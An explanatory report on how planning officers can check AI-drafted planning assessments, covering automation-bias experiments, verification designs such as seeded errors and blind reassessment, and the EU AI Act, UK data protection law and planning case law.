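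The explanation people see after their first decision also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants decided first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw the advice and an ordinary explanation from the start. A rebuttal of someone's own choice is persuasive even when it is wrong, so planning software should probably show the officer where their decision differs from the AI's and the relevant evidence, without arguing for the AI's choice.

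Cognitive forcing can also use questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks, such as a report on product reviews. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase mental load. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse.

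Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although the questions worked less well. People in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment also gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A council that chose between designs by surveying its officers could easily pick a less effective one. It also can't rely on officers feeling unsure to prompt a closer look. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent were often highly confident while missing faults that produced no visible failure.

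For a householder application, the officer would look at the drawings, photographs and constraints map, then write three or four lines before the software showed its draft. They might write, "Two-storey rear extension, three metres deep. Main issue is daylight to next door's kitchen. Probably refuse unless they set it back." The software would then list any differences between the note and the draft in the facts, the issues and the recommendation. It could also display one question about the draft's assumptions, such as what it assumes about the neighbouring house. This would take perhaps five to ten minutes. It would be a waste of time if officers routinely typed "looks fine", so a manager would need to read some of the notes.

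### Why explanations can make things worse

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether showing people an AI's reasons helps them see when those reasons are bad. Working with an AI about as accurate as they were, 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test.

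On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. The explanations didn't improve accuracy further, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, such explanations didn't reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes.

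For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. If a beer review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, and the software highlights only the praise, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint. A draft planning assessment can mislead in the same way if it quotes the policy paragraph that supports an extension but leaves out the exception in the next paragraph.

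Bansal and colleagues classified 409 participants' accounts of how they had worked. Only 17 said they used the explanations to test the AI's reasoning, and 29 said they used them to read faster. Explanations written by experts didn't produce significantly better decisions, although participants liked them more.

### Making the check cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking. An explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

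One study used mazes to test whether showing people an AI's route helped them catch its errors. The AI suggested which exit a maze led to and was right 80% of the time. Some of the 340 participants in the first experiment also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Solving a maze of that size took much more effort than following the highlighted route.

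The form of the explanation mattered too. On the medium mazes, written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce over-reliance, because people had to translate each word into a move. People also relied less on wrong answers when the reward for accuracy was higher, whereas a small bonus had no effect in the emissions experiment.

Drawing on the wider literature, Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, however good the explanation is. Planning assessments include both kinds of task. An officer can quickly check a dormer's height if the software opens the right drawing, but no linked document would let them verify that the dormer would harm the street.

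For facts, then, each claim should link to the exact place that proves it:

- A policy link should open the whole policy, including its exceptions, at the relevant sentence.
- A link to a drawing should open the latest revision with the dimension marked.
- A map link should show the site boundary, the constraint and the date of the map.

If a draft contains 80 statements of fact and an officer needs two minutes to find and check the source for each, checking them all takes 160 minutes. If the right passage opens beside each statement and checking takes 15 seconds, the total falls to 20 minutes. That would make it realistic to check every fact in a householder report, a much bigger improvement than a better-written explanation could offer.

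The mazes were an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route. A planning draft can cite a real and relevant policy and still misapply it. Officers also might not open the links. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes a trial court that relied in its order on nonexistent cases cited by a lawyer.

Links are less helpful for catching omissions. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a summary can use only statements found in its source and still reverse the source's meaning by leaving something out. It also cites research on AI summaries of clinical records, which found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

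Planning software could make some omissions easier to catch by listing every constraint it looked for, including those it didn't find, with entries such as "Conservation area: none found, council map of March 2026". An officer who knows the street could then see that the entry was wrong. For neighbours' letters, the software could show which letter each point in the summary came from and put any letter that contributed nothing at the top. If three of forty letters went unused, reading those three would take a few minutes, while rereading all forty might take an hour.

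Breaking a check into stages also helps. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better at verifying an AI's data analysis when they could see and edit its separate steps and assumptions. Extract already works somewhat like this. *Extract evaluation* explains that positioning the map and tracing the boundary are independent steps, so one can fail while the other remains useful. A reviewer can first check whether the roads line up and then whether the outline follows the right line. Both problems are harder to spot from the finished shape alone.

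### Marking what the AI is unsure about

If an AI marked the doubtful passages in its answer, officers could spend their limited time checking those. The simplest version shows one confidence figure for the whole answer, which doesn't seem to help much. Buçinca and colleagues showed people the AI's confidence alongside its explanation when that confidence was low, and they did no better than with the explanation alone.

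In Bansal and colleagues' study, some participants set their own confidence threshold for accepting the AI's answers. These thresholds ranged from 65% to 100%, so the same confidence figure would have led some people to accept an answer and others to check it. The researchers also tried an adaptive version that presented arguments for both possible answers when the AI was less confident. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. They still had to work out the right answer and catch the mistakes that the AI made confidently.

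A mark on a specific place or sentence is more useful because it shows the officer what to check. In the street-photograph study, colouring the uncertain edges of boxes led people to adjust those edges more often. In a householder report, the software could mark a boundary height as doubtful because the scan was blurred, or a separation distance because two drawings disagreed. On a map, it could draw a boundary as solid where the boundary follows a clear edge and dotted where it crosses an open field.

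The marks must pick out the real errors, though. Suppose a batch of reports contains 1,000 statements, 20 of them wrong, and the software marks 100 as doubtful, including 12 of the wrong ones. An officer who checks only the marked statements does a tenth of the work and can find 60% of the errors. This is efficient, but the other eight errors are now in text that looks safe. The soldiers who searched for highlighted targets paid less attention to everything else, and officers might do the same with unmarked statements. An authority could reduce this risk by having officers also check a few unmarked statements chosen at random.

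### Running the tool more than once

Another way to find doubtful output is to run the tool several times and compare the results. If two runs put a house inside the conservation area and one puts it outside, an officer should look at the map. The software should compare the facts, issues and recommendations rather than the wording, which will vary anyway. The extra runs need only computer time, so most of the extra work for officers is checking the disagreements.

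Running an AI repeatedly can't reveal an error that it makes every time. Extract's three runs were all poor for 22% of documents and mixed for another 14%, so a single run was poor about 27–31% of the time. If the runs made mistakes independently, all three would have been poor for only 2–3% of documents (at 30%, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%). The real figure was around seven to twelve times higher.

The runs shared errors because they used the same model and the same faded map with no road names. Likewise, if the council's data leave out a listed building, a planning tool that relies on those data will miss it every time.

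Extract produced at least one poor draft for 36% of documents. The drafts were of mixed quality for 14% of all documents, so differences in quality between runs would have flagged only about 39% of the documents with a poor draft. The true share flagged by disagreement could be higher, because three poor drafts might each put the boundary in a different wrong place. Even so, agreement between runs is too weak a reason to skip the review.

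Using different models should help more. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) finds that language models are surprisingly uncorrelated in which errors they catch, but notes that a pool of models might still miss whole categories of error. *Flow-by-Flow* similarly says that cross-checking by several models reduces errors without eliminating them. For example, two models that read the same out-of-date drawing can both describe it correctly but be wrong about the proposal.

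### Planting known errors

Airports test baggage screeners on the job. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that screeners get feedback and the system records the share of planted threats each one finds. At many airports that follow EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the planted threats on average.

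Planting errors may also make people better at finding real ones, because it makes errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, adding trials with a planted letter raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms.

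The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted letters were Ts, students became better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os. So if a council plants only wrong measurements, its officers may get better at checking measurements and still overlook a missing policy. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers to test AI reviewers, deleting important passages as well as altering others. Planning authorities should likewise plant omissions as well as incorrect details.

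The planted errors must also look real. In one study, 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 test images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags. If people can recognise a test, their score is a weaker measure of how they would do with a real threat. For planning, the best planted errors would be copies of mistakes that the same tool had already made in other cases.

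Suppose a council plants one error in every twentieth householder draft and has planted 50 by the end of the year. Officers find 35, so the catch rate is 35/50, or 70%. But 50 is a small sample. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

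With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 50, this gives a range of about 56% to 81%. If officers found 140 out of 200 errors, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%. An individual officer who found 7 out of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 40% to 89%, so ranking staff on such a test would be unfair.

The catch rate also lets the council estimate how many real errors got through. If officers corrected 63 real material errors in the same year, and they catch 70% of such errors, there were about 90 in total and 27 got through. Because the catch rate could be from 56% to 81%, the number missed could be from about 15 to 49. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones.

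The council would benefit from recording each kind of error separately. The 35 catches might consist of 23 out of 25 wrong measurements (92%) and 12 out of 25 missing constraints (48%), which would call for quite different action from a 70% catch rate for both kinds. The council should also record how often officers change sound drafts, because the seeded errors alone can't measure false alarms.

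A false threat disappears from the screener's display and was never in the bag. A false sentence in an officer's report could end up in the papers behind a legal decision, so the council would need a strict procedure for removing it:

1. A member of staff who is not handling the case plants the error in a copy of the draft and keeps the clean version and a record of the change.
2. The officer reviews the copy, which stays off the public register and does not go to the applicant, neighbours or consultees.
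3. As soon as the officer submits the review, the software reveals the error and restores the correct text, whether or not the officer found it.
4. The officer rereads every part of the assessment that the error could have affected, since a false height may also have changed their view on daylight.
5. The software blocks the decision until a second member of staff has compared the final report with the clean version and confirmed that the error is gone.

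A safer alternative is to plant errors in closed cases and mix them into a monthly training session. This can't affect a real decision, but officers know they are being tested and will probably read more carefully. A council could start with closed cases and use live ones only once its software had reliably removed the planted errors in trials. Either way, it should tell officers that it plants errors, though not where. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists a similar option for testing reviewers in its guidance *Human review*, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

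### A second reader

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%, because both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In practice, they often miss the same errors. If the second reviewer finds only a fifth of what the first one missed, the total rises to 76%.

The evidence on whether adding a second reviewer helps is mixed. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs did no better than people working alone. Becker and colleagues mention one study in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it didn't. They also warn that double reading may be too expensive in practice.

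A second reader who sees both the AI's draft and a colleague's approval of it has two reasons to agree. It would be better for them to work from the application file and write down the main facts, issues and outcome before seeing either. That might take half an hour or more for a loft conversion, compared with five minutes for a quick sign-off, so few councils could do this for every householder application. They could reserve it for cases where repeated runs of the tool give different results, or where the officer's first note and the AI's draft point to different decisions. The second reader would then do the job that Agudo and colleagues wanted a third party to do.

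### Reassessing a random sample

An authority has to choose some cases for a second review at random, including ones where the officer approved the AI's draft unchanged, because reviewing only the doubtful cases would miss errors that nobody suspected. A second officer assesses each chosen case without seeing the draft or the original decision. A third person then compares the two assessments and decides whether any difference is a material error or a reasonable difference of opinion.

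Suppose a council decides 1,000 householder applications a year, each of which used to take 100 minutes to assess. A 58% time saving would free about 967 hours. Fully reassessing 50 cases would take 83 hours, or roughly 9% of the time saved, plus the time to compare the results. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out whether the tool is safe to use.

Checking 50 cases can reveal a serious problem, but it can't prove that errors are rare. Even if the second officers found no material errors, the true rate could still be almost 6%. If all 15 councils in the PlanAssist trial did the same and found none in 750 cases, they could put the rate below about 0.4%, assuming the second officers would have noticed any errors.

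*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each output, whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with that review, what defects turned up later, how serious they were, and how long each took to find. The time to discovery matters a lot in planning, because a council can correct a wrong measurement before it issues the decision but may be able to do little about one that a neighbour discovers after the builders have finished.

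Where possible, the council should do the reassessment before it issues the decision, so it can still fix any errors. This is slower and could make the council miss the eight-week deadline. Reassessing closed cases avoids the delay and still measures the error rate, but doesn't help the people those cases affected. The federal reviews of transit forecasts had a similar drawback, since the comparison came years after the decision.

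### Letting the person draft and the AI check

An officer could also write the assessment first and then ask an AI to look for mistakes. Agudo and colleagues favour this order because the person does the thinking before any AI influences them. In Bansal and colleagues' sample, 102 of the 409 people said they made their own decision and used the AI to double-check it.

An AI checker could be good at catching errors that people overlook. It can compare every measurement in the report with the drawings, look for a misplaced "not", and list any constraint or objection that the officer hasn't mentioned. It can also check the fortieth loft conversion of the month as thoroughly as the first.

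*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* shows how an authority could test such a checker, by planting errors in finished reports and counting how many it finds. But the paper's test didn't measure false alarms. If a checker raises twelve points about every report and eleven are trivial, officers will soon stop reading them. An officer who expects the checker to find mistakes may also proofread less carefully and treat a lack of warnings as proof that the report is sound.

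A checker can also lead a competent officer to abandon a correct decision, as the supposed AI did with many participants in the guilt experiments. A specific reason to look again, such as "the council's map shows a protected tree that is missing from the report", would be safer than a verdict such as "refusal is not justified", because the officer can check the tree in a minute.

The main drawback is that the officer still writes the report, so most of the promised time saving disappears. As a compromise, the AI could fill in the site history, measurements and policy list, the officer could write the planning judgement, and the AI could then check that judgement for omissions.

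### Who checks the planners?

Garry Miley, an architect and lecturer, argued against treating the planning officer as the standard for judging the AI. He wrote in The Journal, an Irish news site, in November 2026 that Ireland's system depends on planners having near-perfect judgement, which few people have, and that the results are inconsistent. He suggested that some systems would benefit from having "computers in the loop" to monitor the humans.

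Miley gives no figures on how often planners disagree or get things wrong, but Extract captured more dates correctly than people had, which supports his point. CNIL (2024), a paper from the French data protection authority, also warns that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, whether people accept its suggestions blindly or reject them on principle.

An AI can be consistent and still be wrong. Miley would train the AI on previous decisions, and if those were too lenient about neighbours' daylight, the AI would be too lenient every time. He would also replace vague policies with precise ones, such as a limit of seven storeys around St Stephen's Green in Dublin. An AI could apply that rule reliably, but people would first have to decide that seven was the right number. He would leave humans to judge harder design questions, such as what makes a good entrance to a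 shopping centre.

To tell whether AI drafting reduces errors, an authority would have to reassess a random sample of reports written without AI as well as reviewed AI drafts, ideally before every officer has the tool. If officers' own reports contain material errors in 5% of cases and reviewed AI drafts do in 3%, the AI has reduced errors even though reviewers miss some of its mistakes.

### Comparing the choices

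The times below are rough estimates for one householder application, and the ratings of the evidence reflect how well it would transfer to planning.

| Design choice | Strength of evidence | Cost in time | Errors it addresses best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer records a view first | Moderate but mixed; several experiments with non-experts | 5–10 minutes | Wrong recommendations and issues the officer would have noticed unaided |
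| One question about the draft's assumptions | Limited; one experiment on writing tasks | 1–2 minutes | Hidden assumptions about the site or proposal |
| General explanation of the AI's answer | Good evidence that it often fails | Extra reading time | None reliably |
| Links to the exact source | Moderate, but indirect; experiments with mazes | About 20 minutes to check 80 facts | Wrong measurements, quotations and map readings |
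| List of everything the tool looked for | Untested in these studies | 2–5 minutes | Missing constraints and ignored letters |
| Doubtful passages or places marked | Limited and mixed | A few minutes, and may save time | Errors that the tool can recognise as uncertain |
| Repeated runs | Limited; Extract's results show many shared errors | Mostly computer time | Errors that vary from run to run |
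| Seeded errors | Moderate for rare visual targets; untested on reports | A few minutes per seeded draft, plus preparation | Kinds of error that resemble the planted ones |
| Second reader | Mixed | 5 minutes for a sign-off, 30 or more for an independent view | Errors outside the first officer's knowledge |
| Random blind re-assessment | Sound as a way to measure errors; little evidence that it prevents them | About 100 minutes per sampled case | All kinds, including omissions, if the second officer notices them |
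| Officer drafts and AI checks | Limited | Most of the drafting time | Slips and omissions in human work |

A council can't use all of these measures on every loft conversion, and doesn't need to. EDPS (2026), a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends more formal and robust oversight for decisions that pose a high risk to people and lighter oversight for the rest. A rear extension with no neighbours nearby might need only the officer's first note and the source links, while one beside a listed building might justify an independent second reader.

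In the lighter version, the first note would take 5 to 10 minutes and checking facts would take 20. Of the 42 minutes left for an assessment in the earlier example, that would leave 12 to 17 for a site photograph, the design judgement and any corrections, which might be enough for a simple case. A council that wanted to cut the time to 20 minutes would have to drop some of the checks, and should first use seeded errors or blind re-assessment to find out which errors those checks had been catching.

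## What do laws and professional rules require of the person who signs?

An English council could skip every check in that table and still grant permission lawfully, as long as the officer's report contained no serious mistake. The rules for planners mostly make a person responsible for the outcome and give that person the power to change it. They don't require a council to find out how many of an AI's errors its officers catch. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this, but it probably doesn't cover planning tools.

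### The AI Act and automation bias

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, so it can bind a planning authority in Dublin or Hamburg but not one in England. Article 14 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output too much, which the Act calls automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. The Act doesn't mention the opposite problem, in which people ignore good advice.

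Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act explicitly gives only providers the duty to make people aware of automation bias, although deployers control some of its causes. A provider can redesign the screen and write the instructions, but only the planning authority decides how many reports an officer handles each week. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty wherever they control the causes.

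Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning on the login screen is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that means little if nobody assesses whether the measures worked. Skitka's students had such a warning and still followed most of the wrong instructions. If the courts agreed with Laux and Ruschemeier, providers would have to show some results, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

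It would also be hard to prove that a provider had failed. One wrong decision doesn't establish automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. The right decision is often uncertain too, since two good planners can disagree about whether a dormer harms the street. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could study what the system told its users and check the time stamps on their decisions. If an officer had approved thirty long reports in four hours, an average of one every eight minutes, an expert could reasonably doubt that the officer had checked them.

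All of this applies only to high-risk systems. A system can qualify because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Annex III doesn't list planning permission. A tool that helped decide who receives housing assistance would probably qualify under the entry on public benefits, but one that drafts a report on a loft conversion probably wouldn't. The classification also ignores whether a system's design encourages automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, so a tool isn't high-risk just because it writes unusually persuasive reports.

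The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, they start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

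The nearest British equivalent is in data protection law. Until February 2026, with narrow exceptions, organisations could not make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people entirely by computer. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this near-ban with a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. People affected by an automated decision must be able to get information about it, make their case, contest it and have a human intervene.

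*Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, lists three conditions for these rules to apply. The system must make a decision about a person, the decision must be significant, and it must be "solely automated", with no meaningful human involvement.

It's unclear whether a householder application meets the first condition, because the decision is about a building but also determines what the owners may do with their home. Either way, the third condition will usually decide whether the safeguards apply. A council can point to the PlanAssist trial's promise that an officer approves every decision, and say that a human is meaningfully involved and the safeguards therefore don't apply.

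According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, human involvement is meaningful only if it is active and genuine and the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Clicking "approve" on an unread draft therefore shouldn't count. PlanAssist's officers can change the outcome, but so could the reviewers in the hypothetical office B, who could hardly tell faulty drafts from sound ones. Those reviewers' involvement would probably count as meaningful even though it did almost no good.

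The law gives some protection against the worst reviews. If an officer approved every draft unread, the decisions could count as solely automated, and applicants would then have the right to have a human look again. But an applicant would first have to suspect that nobody had read the draft, and the evidence would be in the council's own logs. Unread approvals are a realistic worry because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

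On 31 March 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a consultation on draft guidance about automated decision-making. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO believes the law has changed from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", which would measure whether reviewers notice errors, but organisations do not have to use it.

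### Telling an inspector how you checked

The Planning Inspectorate asks people what checks they made. It first published guidance on AI in September 2024 and revised it in February and September 2026.

| | September 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the AI tool | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label AI content in the document itself | Yes | No, a short statement is enough | No, but the statement should identify the parts |
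| Take responsibility for accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Say what checks you made | No | Yes | Yes |
| Councils must supply the originals behind AI summaries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

The first version of the Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* (2024) was mostly about where the material came from, while later versions put more weight on what the person did with it. When a case involves several experts, each expert who used AI should now make a separate declaration. People don't need to declare spelling and grammar tools.

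The Planning Inspectorate wants the original documents because a summary could leave out a material consideration, but someone still has to read the originals to find what was left out.

The rule about checks is weaker than it looks, because the Inspectorate's model declaration doesn't say how the checks were done. In the model, a planning agent has used AI to research the site's history, find relevant policies, create an image and summarise objections. The agent then states, "I have cross checked all of these for accuracy." An agent could sign that after opening every policy, or after only skimming the list and recognising most of the names. A statement such as "I opened all 14 policies and corrected two" would give the inspector far more information.

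The declaration may still make people more careful, because they are putting their name to it. An inspector could also treat improper use of AI as unreasonable behaviour and make one side pay some of the other's costs. But Haycock notes that the guidance isn't legally binding. He also describes a growing number of extremely long public submissions that contain factual errors and don't declare any use of AI. Council planning officers face the same problem, and may be checking an AI's summary of objections that another AI wrote.

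For council officers, the main limitation is that the guidance covers only material sent to the Inspectorate. A council that drafts a report with AI has to declare that to the Inspectorate if the applicant appeals. An approved loft conversion will rarely reach the Inspectorate.

Professional bodies also hold the individual responsible. The RICS Land Journal, published by the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, tells members who prepare or review AI-assisted submissions that they, not the software, are responsible for verifying them. Citing a 2024 report from the architects' institute RIBA, it adds that software suppliers have no legal liability for invented output. But a general duty to verify doesn't specify which of 80 statements a surveyor should check, or how thoroughly.

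### When a mistake makes a permission unlawful

Courts sometimes cancel a planning permission because of an error in the officer's report. The Court of Appeal (2017) summarised the test for this in *Mansell v Tonbridge and Malling*, a dispute about new houses on a Kent site with a barn and a bungalow. The officer had advised councillors that, even if they refused permission, the owner could convert the barn into three homes and replace the bungalow. The court found nothing wrong with this advice.

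The test is whether, on a fair reading of the whole report, the officer "materially misled" the councillors about something relevant to their decision and nobody corrected the error in time. The court excuses minor mistakes, and will hold a decision unlawful only if the councillors would or might have decided differently without the bad advice.

The court gave three examples of serious faults by an officer: getting an important fact wrong, misstating what a policy means, and leaving out something on which councillors needed advice. A drafting tool can make all three mistakes. TLT's *Court flags misleading planning report* describes an example of the third, in which a court found a report materially misleading after a human officer failed to list two policies from the development plan.

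This test applies to the report, not to how carefully the officer checked it. A court may cancel a permission over one material error that an officer missed after a full day of checking an AI's draft, yet a draft signed unread passes if it happens to be right. That makes sense for a court deciding whether one permission should stand, but a council can't conclude from a lack of court cases that its officers are checking carefully.

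Judges developed the test for reports that officers write for councillors, and when a senior officer makes the decision, there are no councillors to mislead. That officer must still take account of every material consideration, and failing to do so is an error of law. A planning officer who approves an AI draft that omits an important consideration could therefore lose in court too.

A report is safer when its writers admit what they don't know than when they wrongly claim certainty. In 2024 Norfolk County Council approved a recycling centre in a protected landscape near Cromer. Its planning officers had not considered a quarry about 600 metres away, outside the protected area, although the quarry's owner had told the applicant's consultants in 2019 that the centre might be able to move there. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hilltop Experiences Limited, R (on the application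 of) v Norfolk County Council* (2026), the omission came to light because the owner saw a newspaper article about the court case and contacted the business bringing it. The owner saw the article in February 2025, eight months after the council had granted permission.

The court upheld the planning permission, although officers had told councillors that they "cannot categorically say" that no suitable land was available elsewhere and had criticised the search for sites as out of date. A report that openly accepts that better sites may exist isn't unlawful just because it fails to name one, the court held, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hilltop Experiences v Norfolk County Council*. If an AI had drafted the officers' statement as "No suitable sites are available outside the protected landscape", the sentence would have read better but been false. An officer reviewing a draft should be especially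 wary of statements that something does not exist, since the tool may only have failed to find it.

Outsiders can also point out mistakes in a report before the decision. Councils must publish committee reports at least a week before the meeting, which gives the officer a chance to issue a correction if someone spots an error, as Local Government Lawyer's *Draft planning committee reports* explains. But this works only if the council acts on the comments. In York, a parish council wrote to the city about errors in a published report on a proposed care home. The city approved the home, and two residents had to go to the High Court, which cancelled the permission because of a material error in the report, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Court quashes planning permission for care home over error in officer report*.

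An officer may also show the draft to the applicant. Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court gives guidance on sharing draft Officer Reports in planning applications* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to an Isle of Wight officer who had shared a draft with the applicant and used the applicant's comments in the final report. Applicants know their own drawings and would quickly notice a wrong height, but they have much less reason to mention a missing policy that would have counted against them.

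### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

The same imbalance continues after the decision. If an applicant appeals against a refusal, an inspector makes the planning judgement again. Inspectors allowed 31% of the main type of planning appeal between July and September 2025, according to the Planning Inspectorate (2025). A successful appeal does not necessarily mean the refusal was a mistake, because the inspector may have weighed the same facts differently. Still, a council that loses an appeal gets a written explanation of why the inspector disagreed.

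A neighbour can challenge an approval only in court, normally within six weeks, and the court won't reassess how much an extension darkens the kitchen next door. A challenge to an AI-drafted report can therefore succeed only on a legal fault, such as a missing policy or a materially wrong measurement.

Suppose officers fail to catch 40 faulty AI reports in a year, of which 20 wrongly recommend refusal and 20 wrongly recommend approval. Eight of the refused applicants appeal and six win, but no neighbour goes to court. The council learns about six wrong refusals and no wrong approvals. If a software update then turned all 20 wrong refusals into wrong approvals, the council would lose no appeals, even though officers were still missing 40 errors.

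A council that judged a drafting tool by its appeal record would therefore have a reason to prefer one that approves too much. The trials' organisers could avoid this by reassessing approvals as well as refusals, and by looking at complaints from neighbours.

### The committee's second look

Until October 2026, a neighbour could also try to persuade a local councillor to bring the case to the planning committee. Each council had its own rules for this. Norfolk's recycling centre went to committee partly because more than three outside parties had objected.

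The National Scheme of Delegation replaced those local rules on 31 October 2026. Officers now decide nearly all householder applications, small commercial schemes and developments of up to nine homes. Lester Aldridge's *National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026) explains that these cases can't go to committee just because they are controversial or because a councillor asks. Exceptions include applications for work the owner has already done.

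An officer also decides larger schemes by default. A scheme can go to a committee only if a senior officer and a senior councillor both agree that it raises a significant issue.

The government argues that committees should concentrate on the developments that matter most to their area, and that consistent rules will make decisions faster and more predictable. It also wants to use experienced professional planners more. The change is smaller than it may sound, because officers already made 96% of decisions in the second quarter of 2024, up from 75% in 2000, according to MHCLG's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Town and Country Planning* (2026).

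The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, supports faster decisions but objects to councillors losing the power to call in a case. In *Planning committee reform*, the LGA asked for a way to send even a small application to committee in exceptional circumstances, such as when the planning issues are complex, but the government didn't add one. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Are You Ready For The National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026) reports that four councils voted against adopting the national scheme of delegation, unanimously in Fenland's case, but that it binds them anyway.

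Sending fewer cases to committee could mean catching fewer AI errors, because the 4% of cases that used to go there were not a random sample. Councillors often called in a case because a resident had complained, and some of those residents will have noticed a real mistake. A councillor who lives nearby may also know about an extension that is missing from the base map.

However, committee members mostly work from the officer's report, so they can easily repeat its errors, as Kingsland's council did with ChatGPT's. They can also introduce their own. Irwin Mitchell's *Planning permission overturned for irrational reasoning and apparent bias* reports that in 2026 a court cancelled a permission that councillors in North Devon had granted against the officer's advice, finding that the council had acted irrationally and with apparent bias. The more important loss without a committee meeting may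 be the week in which the public can read the report before anyone decides, because the rule requiring that week doesn't apply.

MHCLG will monitor whether committees overturn officers' recommendations less often. A fall could mean that the recommendations have improved, or that cases with mistakes no longer reach a committee. The ministry must publish a review by 31 October 2028, ten months after it hopes to have offered PlanAssist to all of England. The LGA's *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* (2026) asks for that review in 2027. An earlier review would have less data but could influence the tool's rollout.

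### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green, who found in experiments that people couldn't judge when a risk score was reliable, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In a 2022 article he examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by promising that a person will check it, without showing that the check works. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who signed.

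Parts of this describe English planning fairly well. The promise that an officer approves every PlanAssist decision responds to the worry about errors, but nobody has published the share of errors that officers catch. An officer who misses one of the tool's errors is also easier to blame than the supplier or the ministry.

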